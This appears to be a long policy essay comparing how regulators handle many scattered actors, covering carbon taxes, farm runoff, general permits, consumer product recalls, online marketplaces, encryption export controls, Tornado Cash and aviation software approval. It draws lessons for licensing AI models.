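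| Fuel | Share of US emissions | Upstream collection points | Downstream alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 34% | 146 refineries | 247 million vehicles, plus other users |
| Coal | 29% | 1,438 mines | 1,470 generating units, plus industrial users |
| Natural gas | 16% | 500 largest operators | Millions of homes and businesses |

The upstream column totals 2,084. Adding the 55 places where natural gas can enter or leave the country brings that to 2,139, not counting importers of other fuels.

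The advantage of taxing upstream is clearest for petroleum, because there are about 1.7 million vehicles for every refinery. If auditing a refinery cost $100,000 a year and checking a car cost $10, auditing all the refineries would cost under $15 million and checking all the cars almost $2.5 billion. For coal, taxing upstream hardly changes the number of sites to monitor. Metcalf and Weisbach still prefer to tax the mines, partly because many of them also release methane that the government could tax at the same place.

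Governments can count carbon upstream because a given amount of fuel releases the same amount of carbon dioxide no matter who burns it or where, so they can tax the fuel without measuring the exhaust. Metcalf and Weisbach would make exceptions for products that nobody burns, such as asphalt, and for carbon that a plant captures and stores. The tax also raises prices down the supply chain, so drivers would still have a reason to use less gasoline even though the government would collect the tax only from the refinery.

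Two power plants can burn identical coal but emit very different amounts of sulfur if only one has a scrubber, so the acid rain program had to measure emissions at the smokestack. Regulators can measure something further upstream, such as the fuel a plant burns, only if it reliably predicts the eventual harm.

### Farms and the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit to discharge pollution from a "point source", a distinct outlet such as a factory pipe or a sewage outfall. "Nonpoint" pollution washes off land over a wide area, and farms produce a lot of it in the form of soil, manure and fertilizer. Large animal feedlots count as point sources, but the act exempts farm stormwater and water draining back from irrigated fields. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Investigate Midwest that the act therefore doesn't directly regulate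 the vast majority of pollution from growing crops.

When a river or lake is too polluted, the state calculates how much of each pollutant the water can take and sets targets for the sources. For *Clean Water Act* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed state officials about a representative sample of 191 such plans, all at least five years old. The officials reported that 83 percent of the plans had met their targets for point sources, but only 20 percent had met them for nonpoint sources. WEF's *GAO Report Recommends Clean Water Act Regulate Farm Discharges* (2014) cites GAO's estimate that, at past rates of funding and restoration, fixing the waters damaged by nonpoint pollution would take more than 1,000 years.

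For nonpoint pollution, the act relies mostly on grants and voluntary projects. GAO's *Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2012) reports that these had helped restore more than 350 bodies of water since 2000, although 28 percent of projects missed at least one objective. But EPA can't order a landowner to control runoff.

In the 1970s, EPA tried to exempt several kinds of small source, including farms, from needing permits, arguing that it couldn't process so many applications. A federal appeals court ruled in 1977 that EPA had no power to exempt them and suggested that it issue permits for whole classes of polluters. Congress then exempted irrigation drainage later that year and farm stormwater in 1987, so the court's suggestion was never properly tested on farms. Extending permits to farms would still mean covering about 1.9 million of them, and farmers have considerable political influence.

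Runoff is also hard to measure because it leaves a field along its whole edge, mostly when it rains, and mixes with runoff from neighboring fields before anyone can sample it. GAO's *Water Quality* (2000) reported that states had much more of the data they needed for point sources than for nonpoint sources.

Regulating fertilizer factories instead of farms would reduce the number of firms but wouldn't give regulators a good measure of the pollution. Metcalf and Weisbach discuss this problem for nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that farm soils release when they contain a lot of nitrogen. The amount depends on the soil, the drainage and how the farmer works the land, so a fertilizer tax could match emissions only on average. It might also push farmers toward manure, which releases nitrous oxide too.

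We can't tell from GAO's figures of 83 and 20 percent how much of the gap comes from poor measurement and how much from weak law, because the point sources had both outlets to sample and binding permits. GAO emphasized the law and asked Congress to reconsider the voluntary approach. By April 2017 Congress had done nothing, and GAO closed the recommendation. A stronger law would probably help, since officials can check whether a farmer has planted a strip of grass along a stream even if they can't measure the nitrogen. But they would be enforcing a practice rather than a result, and would need to visit a lot of farms.

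### What would count as a meter for software?

Having few sources and being inexpensive to measure are separate conditions, and software can meet one without the other. A handful of companies make the most widely used operating systems, but no instrument measures how much harm those systems do.

Pollution is unusually easy to add up. Two tons of carbon dioxide do roughly twice the damage of one, whoever emits them. By contrast, a program that finds weak passwords is useful to both a company's security staff and an attacker, and ten thousand more copies in the hands of security staff would do no harm. The number of copies, users or lines of code is therefore a poor guide to the damage software does.

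Some harms from software are measurable. Email providers can count spam, and network operators can measure the traffic in an attack meant to knock a website offline. These intermediaries often measure the harm without knowing who wrote the program.

For harms that are rarer or harder to see, regulators have weaker options. They can count incidents, but only after the damage is done and only if victims report it. They can test a product before release, as the EPA does with prototype cars, but Volkswagen showed that software can recognize a test, and here the whole product is software. For AI, regulators would most likely measure training compute, but its effects depend heavily on how the developer uses it, as with fertilizer more than with coal.

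### General permits for many small actors

A licensing office can become overwhelmed if the law makes it review too many applicants. Under the Clean Air Act, a source that emits 100 tons of a pollutant a year may need an operating permit. For most pollutants, that threshold covers large factories, but for carbon dioxide it would have also covered apartment buildings and shops. EPA calculated that the number of permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6 million, so in 2010 it set a much higher threshold for greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that EPA couldn't change the threshold in the statute.

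The usual way to regulate many small actors is with a lighter permit. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) distinguish two approaches. To issue a "specific permit", an agency gathers facts about one applicant's plans, deliberates and writes a permit to fit them. A "general permit", which is the same thing as a general license, covers a whole category of activity. Biber and Ruhl see these as the ends of a spectrum and argue that general permits could handle many environmental problems that come from large numbers of small sources. In *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, Benn and Fewell (2016) agree with respect to the Clean Water Act, but expect individual permits to remain the best tool for individual polluters.

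A general permit saves work by giving up most of the information a license provides. Biber and Ruhl acknowledge in Legal Planet's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (2014) that the agency asks applicants for little or no information and the public gets little or no say. The agency may also lose track of who is doing what, as happened with the exit signs that Walmart lost under a general license.

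A general permit can also cover too broad a category. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests and General Permits* (2016) points out that a general permit makes sense for a local power line with one pole in a wetland, but not for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long. The Army Corps of Engineers used a general permit for most of the Dakota Access pipeline's water crossings by treating each crossing as a separate small project. *General Permits*, a critical reply to Biber and Ruhl, examines a similar problem with seawalls. The Corps has a general permit that mostly covers walls under 500 feet long. One such wall may do little damage, but a long row of them can replace a natural shoreline without any official considering the row as a whole.

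General permits suit activities where each actor can do only limited harm and the agency can correct mistakes later. Most small software developers, like most small online sellers, probably fit that description. But even a small developer doesn't fit it if they release the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

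## Looking for a company that can be held to account: consumer products

The United States government approves very few consumer products before they go on sale. A carmaker needs an EPA certificate for a new model's exhaust emissions, but it certifies the brakes and airbags itself. If they turn out to be dangerous, it has to pay for a recall, and perhaps fines and damages too. This works as long as officials and courts can reach the company responsible, which online shopping has made harder.

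### Standards and self-certification

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, after the lawyer Ralph Nader, in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, accused carmakers of ignoring known dangers. Under the act, a federal agency writes standards for how a car must perform, for example in a crash at a given speed. The maker determines whether a model complies and labels each car to certify that it does. The agency buys some new cars to test, and it can order a recall of any that fail or have a dangerous defect. The United States chose not to license car safety, though it could have required approval of each type of vehicle before sale, as European countries do.

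The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 took a similar approach to household goods and created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to administer it. The commission covers thousands of types of products with a budget of about $151 million a year. Its 2026 budget request was for 459 staff, down from about 545 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*. Since 1981, Congress has required the commission to rely on voluntary industry standards wherever those reduce the risk enough and most companies follow them. No federal standard specifies how to build a toaster, for instance, but big stores seldom stock one without a safety mark from a private laboratory such as UL.

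Where a mandatory rule does apply, the manufacturer or importer must certify that the product complies, as Foley's *CPSC eFiling Begins July 2026* explains.

| Product | What must happen before sale | Can an official refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Car (crash safety) | The maker certifies that it meets federal standards | No |
| Car (exhaust) | The EPA issues a certificate | Yes |
| Mattress | The maker or importer certifies it, using its own fire tests | No |
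| Toy | An independent laboratory tests it, then the maker or importer certifies it | No |
| Most moderate-risk medical devices | The FDA agrees that it is equivalent to a device already on sale | Yes |
| New drug | The FDA approves it on the evidence of clinical trials | Yes |

### After the sale

The commission doesn't check most products in advance, so it has to learn about injuries quickly. Consumers can file reports online, and a sample of about 100 hospitals supplies data on emergency room visits. A company generally has 24 hours to tell the commission after learning that its product may have a seriously hazardous defect.

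Companies have a reason not to report hazards in their products, so the penalty for not reporting has to be large. CPSC announced that the treadmill seller Johnson Health Tech Trading had agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report a fall hazard immediately. That is close to the $17.15 million limit for a related series of violations. The law firm Buchalter (2026) describes a criminal case in which a company was fined $8 million over unreported defects linked to fires and a death.

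The company and the commission usually negotiate a recall. CPSC's *Fantasia Trading Recalls AnkerWork Speakers Due to Risk of Serious Injury* shows how simple the process can be. The owner writes "Recalled" on the speaker in permanent marker, sends the company a photo that also shows the serial number, disposes of the speaker safely and gets a refund.

If a company won't cooperate, the commission can still warn the public. In one week of May 2025 it announced 28 recalls and warnings about Chinese-made products, many without the manufacturer's or retailer's agreement, according to Foley's *CPSC Announces “Record-Breaking Week” of Enforcement Actions Against Chinese Manufacturers*. To force a recall, the commission has to hold a hearing and defend the result in court.

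Recalls work much better on unsold stock than on products people have taken home. In 2017 the commission's staff estimated that about 6 percent of recalled items in consumers' hands were returned, repaired or replaced. Some owners never hear about the recall, and others don't think a cheap product is worth the trouble.

An injured person can also sue. In most states, they must prove that the product was defective and hurt them, but not that the maker was careless. Lawsuits often follow a recall. For example, the appliance company Dupray recalled more than 650,000 steam cleaners that could spray users with hot water, and now faces a proposed class action, reported in Law360's *Dupray Hit With Suit Over Steam Cleaner Recall*.

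### Boilers, meat and drugs

For some products, Congress decided that compensating people after they were injured wasn't enough. Steamboats were the earliest important case. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress responded that year by requiring steamboat owners to get an inspector's certificate, and this requirement made the certificate a license. But the act didn't define a safe boiler, and it left the choice of inspectors to local judges, who knew little about steam.

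Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress passed a much more specific law. It required inspectors to fill each boiler with water and pump up the pressure, so that a weak one would leak during the test instead of bursting on the river. Enforcement was still local and sometimes corrupt. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overcrowded and running on a patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people. Congress set up a national inspection service in 1871.

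Inspection took hold because boats had to come into port, where an inspector could board them, and because the water test predicted boiler failures well. Even so, establishing inspection took three laws and 33 years. On land, private companies did much of the work. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if one blew up.

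Meat inspection suited large fixed plants even better. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, Congress put federal inspectors inside the plants that sold meat across state lines, and meat couldn't leave without passing inspection. The biggest packers opposed this at first but supported it once they saw that a government stamp could win back customers and that taxpayers would cover the inspectors' wages. Smaller competitors found it harder to afford the other costs of complying.

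Drugs got a weaker law on the same day. It dealt with adulteration and false labels but didn't require companies to show that a drug was safe. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide", killing more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it also required evidence that the drug worked. A 1976 law required approval for the riskiest medical devices, with lighter review or none for the rest.

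A drug company is as easy to find and sue as a toaster company, so there must be another reason they are regulated differently. If a toaster catches fire, the owner knows what happened and the maker can recall the rest. A bad drug can kill many people before anyone links the deaths to it, because the patients were already ill. Holding companies accountable after the sale suits products whose early harms are limited and easy to trace. That is true of many uses of AI, but not of a model that could help somebody make a pathogen.

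### Why established companies comply

Large manufacturers have assets that a court can seize, factories that an inspector can visit, and a brand to protect. In April 2021 the commission warned parents about a Peloton treadmill that had killed a child. Peloton called the warning misleading and refused a recall. Less than three weeks later, before the commission had to win a case, Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills and its chief executive apologized.

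Stores help too, because they can take a product off the shelves within hours and program their registers to block its sale. The 1972 act treats an importer as a manufacturer, so even if the commission has no power over a foreign factory, it can hold the American importer responsible.

Holding several companies responsible for the same product also protects consumers when one of them fails. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators that could explode, and carmakers recalled about 67 million of them in the United States. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, but the carmakers still had to replace the airbags at their own expense.

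### A billion small parcels

A shopper who orders directly from a seller abroad may deal with no American importer or store. The "de minimis" exemption in US law made these orders cheap by letting low-value imports in without duty and with little paperwork. Congress created it in 1938 for goods worth up to $1, so that customs officers wouldn't waste time collecting trivial sums, and had raised the limit to $800 by 2016. Exempt shipments grew from 139 million in 2015 to more than 1.36 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026). The 2024 total is about three million shipments for every employee in the safety commission's 2026 budget request.

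The goods inside still had to meet safety rules, but customs officers had little information about the parcels. The agency says the shipping documents often didn't adequately identify the sender, the recipient or the contents.

Chinese goods made up 33 percent of the imports under the safety commission's authority from 2017 to 2026 but more than 75 percent of violations, according to commission estimates cited in ITIF's *CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* (2026). Inspectors find more violations where they look harder, so the actual gap in safety may be smaller. Enforcement is difficult either way, because a small seller abroad may have no American assets or well-known brand, and if a marketplace removes its listings, the seller can open another account under a new name.

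In July 2026 the commission used its power to sue over an "imminent hazard" for the first time in nearly 40 years, according to CPSC (2026). The case concerned bathtub and pool immersion heaters that could burst into flames within minutes. CBS News' *DOJ sues 2 Chinese companies over immersion water heaters* (2026) reports that the government wants a court to order the two companies to recall them. An American court can issue that order, but it may struggle to enforce it against a company with nothing in the country.

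Private victims have the same difficulty, even when the brand is famous. When two people sued the Chinese manufacturer of Instant Pot over a pressure cooker that sprayed them with scalding food, they first had to show that a court in Washington state had jurisdiction. Law360's *Amazon Buy Might Tie Instant Pot Maker To Burn Suit In Wash* reports that the judge let them try to show this through the company's relationship with Amazon, which is based in Seattle.

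The US government suspended the exemption for China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for the rest of the world on August 29. Two customs rules in June 2026 made the suspension indefinite, one of them for parcels sent by post (U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026)). In August 2026, the US Court of International Trade upheld the president's power to suspend the exemption, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026). A statute abolishes the exemption from July 1, 2027.

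Customs has given conflicting accounts of parcel numbers. EMARKETER's *Online shopping habits shifted after the US closed the de minimis loophole* reports that customs told CNN arrivals had fallen from roughly 4 million a day to about 1 million by late August 2025. But customs said in its June 2026 rule that there had been no reduction. A large fall is more believable, because the rule gives no recent count. Specialty Fabrics Review's *CBP collects $1 billion since end of de minimis loophole* (2026) also reports that customs collected duties on 246 million low-value shipments between May and mid-December 2025. That is a little over a million a day, although most countries' parcels remained exempt until the end of August.

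The new procedures give customs more information about each parcel, although the duties themselves don't make products safer. The safety commission is also collecting more. Since July 8, 2026, importers of regulated products have had to file their certificates electronically before the goods enter the country, even for the smallest shipments. CPSC (2026) links this change partly to the millions of shipments going directly to consumers. The certificates feed a system that gives each shipment a risk score, which port staff use to decide what to inspect, according to CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance* (2025). This makes better use of a few inspectors, but a certificate is only a company's promise, and it is of little use if nobody can find that company.

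### Holding the marketplace responsible

When makers are too scattered to pursue, regulators turn to an intermediary they all depend on, which for online goods is usually the marketplace. Almost 92 percent of the Chinese products recalled in the first part of 2025 were tied to e-commerce platforms such as Amazon, Walmart.com and Temu, according to CPSC (2025). A marketplace also has records of who bought each item and how to contact them, which an ordinary store often lacks.

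The commission tested this approach in July 2021, when it filed a complaint against Amazon over more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold through the "Fulfilled by Amazon" program, in which Amazon stores and ships their goods. The products included carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke fire safety rules. Amazon didn't dispute that the products were hazardous but denied that it was responsible for recalling them.

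The 1972 act lets the commission order a recall from a manufacturer, distributor or retailer. It exempts a logistics company that solely receives, holds or transports goods and never owns them. Amazon claimed to be that kind of company, similar to a delivery service, according to Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety*. Amazon had never owned the products, but it ran the website where people bought them and handled customer service and returns, so "solely" was hard to defend. In July 2024 the commission ruled unanimously that Amazon was a distributor.

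Amazon also argued that it had already done enough by messaging the original buyers about a "potential" safety issue and giving them store credit. CPSC considered this inadequate. The credit gave nobody a reason to return or destroy the product, and the messages couldn't reach people who had received one as a gift or bought it secondhand. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), the final order in January 2025 required Amazon to give full refunds to customers who proved they had disposed of the product and to submit monthly progress reports for five years.

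Amazon sued to overturn the orders, but on November 24, 2026, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the commission and dismissed the case, CPSC announced. Amazon may still appeal. It says it has already carried out many of the remedies and is reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). It is hard to know how far the ruling extends because the court sealed its order, as Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026) reports, and the commission's announcement doesn't include the court's reasoning.

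The case over who should recall a faulty carbon monoxide detector took more than five years. Later cases should go faster if the ruling stands. State courts have disagreed about whether injured customers can sue Amazon. A California appeals court allowed it in 2020, in a case about a laptop battery that caught fire, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled the other way in 2021 because Amazon had never owned the product.

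Lawmakers can also require someone to be accountable before the goods arrive. Since December 2024, the European Union has required most consumer products to have a responsible company or representative based in the EU, even if the seller is elsewhere. The EU is also extending product liability to software. A US law in force since 2023 makes online marketplaces verify the identities and bank details of their larger sellers. The marketplaces in effect run a private registration system, which helps only if the seller can still be found after something goes wrong.

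Making a marketplace liable burdens honest small sellers. If Amazon has to pay for their mistakes, it will want test results, insurance or a record of past sales before it lets them in. It would then act as a private licensing office, without the hearings and appeals that a public one must offer. Websites that host AI models would have a similar reason to screen uploaders if the law made them liable for what other people upload.

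The Amazon case also involved goods stored in Amazon's own warehouses. The same argument may not cover a website that only lists products and leaves the seller to mail them from abroad. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, found that only a small fraction of the commission's recent warnings and recalls involved listings on Chinese platforms, and it wants the commission to scrutinize those platforms as closely as the factories. The platforms may be as far away as the sellers, but there are far fewer of them, and the largest have a lot of American business to lose.

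## How earlier attempts to license or restrict software turned out

People can pass a published program to one another without a seller, so regulators can't rely on a marketplace to stop its spread, as they can with a faulty hair dryer. The United States had this trouble with encryption software, which it restricted through export licenses for more than twenty years, and has since had similar trouble with files for printing guns and a program that hides cryptocurrency payments. Yet regulators routinely approve the software in airliners and slot machines.

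### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Vermeer recounts that until the 1970s it had no real commercial use in the United States, and the Defense Department made and used almost all of it. Then businesses began to send sensitive data between computers, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

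The NSA tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. An NSA employee then warned an engineers' society that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and the talk went ahead, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1979 the NSA began to discuss the problem publicly, and academics came to accept a limited security review of their papers.

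The U.S. government classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to export it needed a license. Officials judged programs largely by the length of their keys. A key is a string of bits (binary digits), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Export policy in 1995 | What it took to try the keys |
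|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | Easy to export | Eight days on about 120 workstations, by a researcher in France in 1995 |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | Mostly for banks | 56 hours on a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000, in 1998 |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Individual license, seldom granted | Nobody has done it |

Key length gave officials who restricted encryption exports something exact to check, which most software regulators lack. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. But computers kept getting faster, so the keys that companies were allowed to export protected their customers less every year.

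### PGP and the printed source code

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Somebody put it on the internet and it quickly spread abroad. Federal investigators opened a criminal case against Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a license, according to *When Math Became a Weapon*. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. They would have had to show that he was the exporter, even though anyone abroad could copy the file from a public server, and a conviction wouldn't have removed the copies already made.

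The export rules also restricted source code on a disk but not in a book, a gap that Zimmermann's supporters used. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and another program converts it into the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook, but not a floppy disk containing code printed in the book. MIT Press published PGP's source code in 1995 as a book that a scanner could read easily. Two years later, volunteers in Europe legally scanned some 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

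### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued. In 1996 a federal district judge in San Francisco ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. She then ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning they forced people to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with her by two to one.

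The panel's opinion has no legal force, though people still cite it as if it settled the matter. *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), a September order from the Ninth Circuit, withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government announced looser rules before they could do so, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* explains. The district court dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

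Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a court ruling that still stands. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption licensing, told him that four of his five programs were subject to its rules. It also said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a license to export the electronic version if it contained restricted software.

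In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They sent the question of whether the license requirement was lawful back to the lower court to consider under the newly amended rules. They acknowledged that national security could outweigh free speech, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it in a "direct and material way".

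That ruling binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It entitles programmers to make the government justify restrictions on their code, but not to publish any code they want. In 2001 a different appeals court agreed that code was speech but still upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unscrambling DVDs. The program remained easy to find. A license for publishing AI models would face similar challenges.

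### How the controls ended

By the mid-1990s banks, hospitals and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government, recommended encouraging widespread use of cryptography. Most of the committee's members had security clearances, so officials couldn't easily claim that access to classified information would have changed their minds.

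The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government relaxed its export controls in stages. In late 1996 it eased the rules for financial institutions and for products with "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a decryption key. In 1998 it relaxed controls on 56-bit products and let some customers, such as insurance companies, buy stronger ones. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it listed as supporting terrorism.

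The new encryption export rules took effect on January 14, 2000. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe them as the result of a long struggle that the computer industry believed it had won. A programmer could now publish encryption source code after emailing the government its web address, which made the license for published code something close to registration.

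### What the controls achieved and what they cost

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though they didn't stop determined users. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, and a few American companies made most of that software. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption at home and a 40-bit version abroad. Lotus sold foreign customers a version of its Notes software with 64-bit keys, but gave the NSA a way to learn 24 of the bits, so the agency had to guess only 40. The license worked on these companies because they had offices, revenue and products to lose, but it didn't work on Zimmermann's free program.

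Export limits on encryption also harmed American users. Companies didn't like maintaining separate domestic and export versions, so they were slower to put strong encryption into products sold in the United States. Some of the weak encryption options also stayed in use long after the law changed.

A browser and a website agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection. In the 1990s, programmers included weak "export-grade" methods so that American websites could communicate with browsers sold abroad, and many never removed them. In 2015 researchers showed how to exploit these methods with an attack called FREAK. The attacker intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to ask for an export-grade key. The website sends one, and a flaw in the browser causes it to accept the key. The attacker then cracks the key and can read the traffic. Cracking a key took several hours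 and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

Police and other emergency services had a similar problem with their radios. In 2023 researchers reported that one encryption method in TETRA, a widely used radio standard, had keys that were nominally 80 bits long but gave only 32 bits of protection. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which a laptop can try in about a minute.

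### Gun files and an ownerless program

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times and put copies on file-sharing sites. After years of lawsuits, the Commerce Department took over the rules in 2020. It now requires a license to post gun files online if a printer or machine tool can use them directly, but anyone can still find them. Regulators have had more success with physical parts. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule requiring companies that sell some gun-building kits to have licenses and run background checks on buyers.

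Tornado Cash is an example of software with no owner. It is a "mixer", a set of programs that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and it runs on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record of payments. A user deposits, say, 100 units of the currency in a shared pool, receives a password, and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a different account. Anyone can match the deposit to the withdrawal if the pool has only one user, but this becomes very difficult when there are thousands.

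Developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019. In 2020 they gave up control of its pools in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). At least 20 of its programs became permanent, so not even the developers could change or delete them.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The office had found that criminals used the mixer to launder money, including more than $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed the project's pages, and use of the mixer fell sharply. But its pools kept running, and even the hackers could still withdraw their money.

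Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash sued over the sanctions on it, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the government block foreign "property", and the judges reasoned that an unchangeable program isn't property because nobody can own it or keep others from using it. They suggested that Congress could update the law. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, point out that the ruling may not protect programs that somebody can still change. The government took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, but kept sanctions on one of its developers, Roman Semenov, according to OFAC (2025). *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports that the Treasury said it had reviewed the legal and policy issues such sanctions raise.

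Prosecutors also charged the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict. Later in August a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new unlicensed money transmitting charges over software that is truly decentralized and gives nobody control of users' money.

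Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, was an easier target because Roman Sterlingov ran it as a service that took custody of customers' coins for a fee. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### How regulators approve the software in an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration approves software only as part of an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment. Companies usually follow the industry standard DO-178C, which sorts software by the worst thing that could happen if it failed.

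| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The approval then goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers study how each function could fail, and this determines the software's level.
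2. The company writes a plan for developing and testing the software and asks the FAA to agree to it, ideally before doing most of the work.
3. Programmers write down what the software must do, then design and code it. They keep records that link each piece of code to a requirement, so that a reviewer can spot code that has no purpose.
4. Testers check every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests have exercised.
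5. Reviewers audit the work, typically at four points between the plan and the finished product. Some work for the FAA, and others are company engineers to whom it has delegated the job.
6. The company submits a summary of the work and a list of the exact versions of every file. If the FAA approves the design, the company can install that version and no other. Significant changes need a new approval.

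The testing in the fourth step is strictest at level A. Suppose a program lets the pilot reverse the engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but testers may need as few as 11 tests.

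Much of the safety evidence for aircraft software is about the development process, because testing can't directly prove that the software is safe enough. A catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and running one copy for that long would take about 114,000 years.

The process can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high, and made the software more powerful late in development. Boeing rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. Key FAA officials didn't know about the late change, and the agency had delegated much of the review to Boeing's employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But once the FAA decided to act, it could stop the use of every American copy of the software by grounding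 the planes. It kept them grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had rewritten the program.

### Slot machines, medical devices and money

Nevada licenses the companies that make slot machines and also approves the software for each game. A laboratory checks that the results are random and that the machine will pay back at least 75 percent of the money people bet over time. State inspectors can verify a machine on the casino floor by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Copying makes free software hard to control, but it helps the inspectors here because one approval covers thousands of identical machines, and each takes little time to check. The inspectors also need oversight. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer for Nevada's gaming regulator, secretly altered machines he was supposed to be checking so that accomplices could win.

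Medical software became a serious concern after a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its makers had replaced the physical safety locks of earlier models with faulty software. The FDA reviews the software in riskier devices and some programs that run on an ordinary phone or computer, such as those that look for disease in medical images. Since 2022, a company has been able to include a plan for future changes in its application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This partly solves the problem of licensing software that is updated often.

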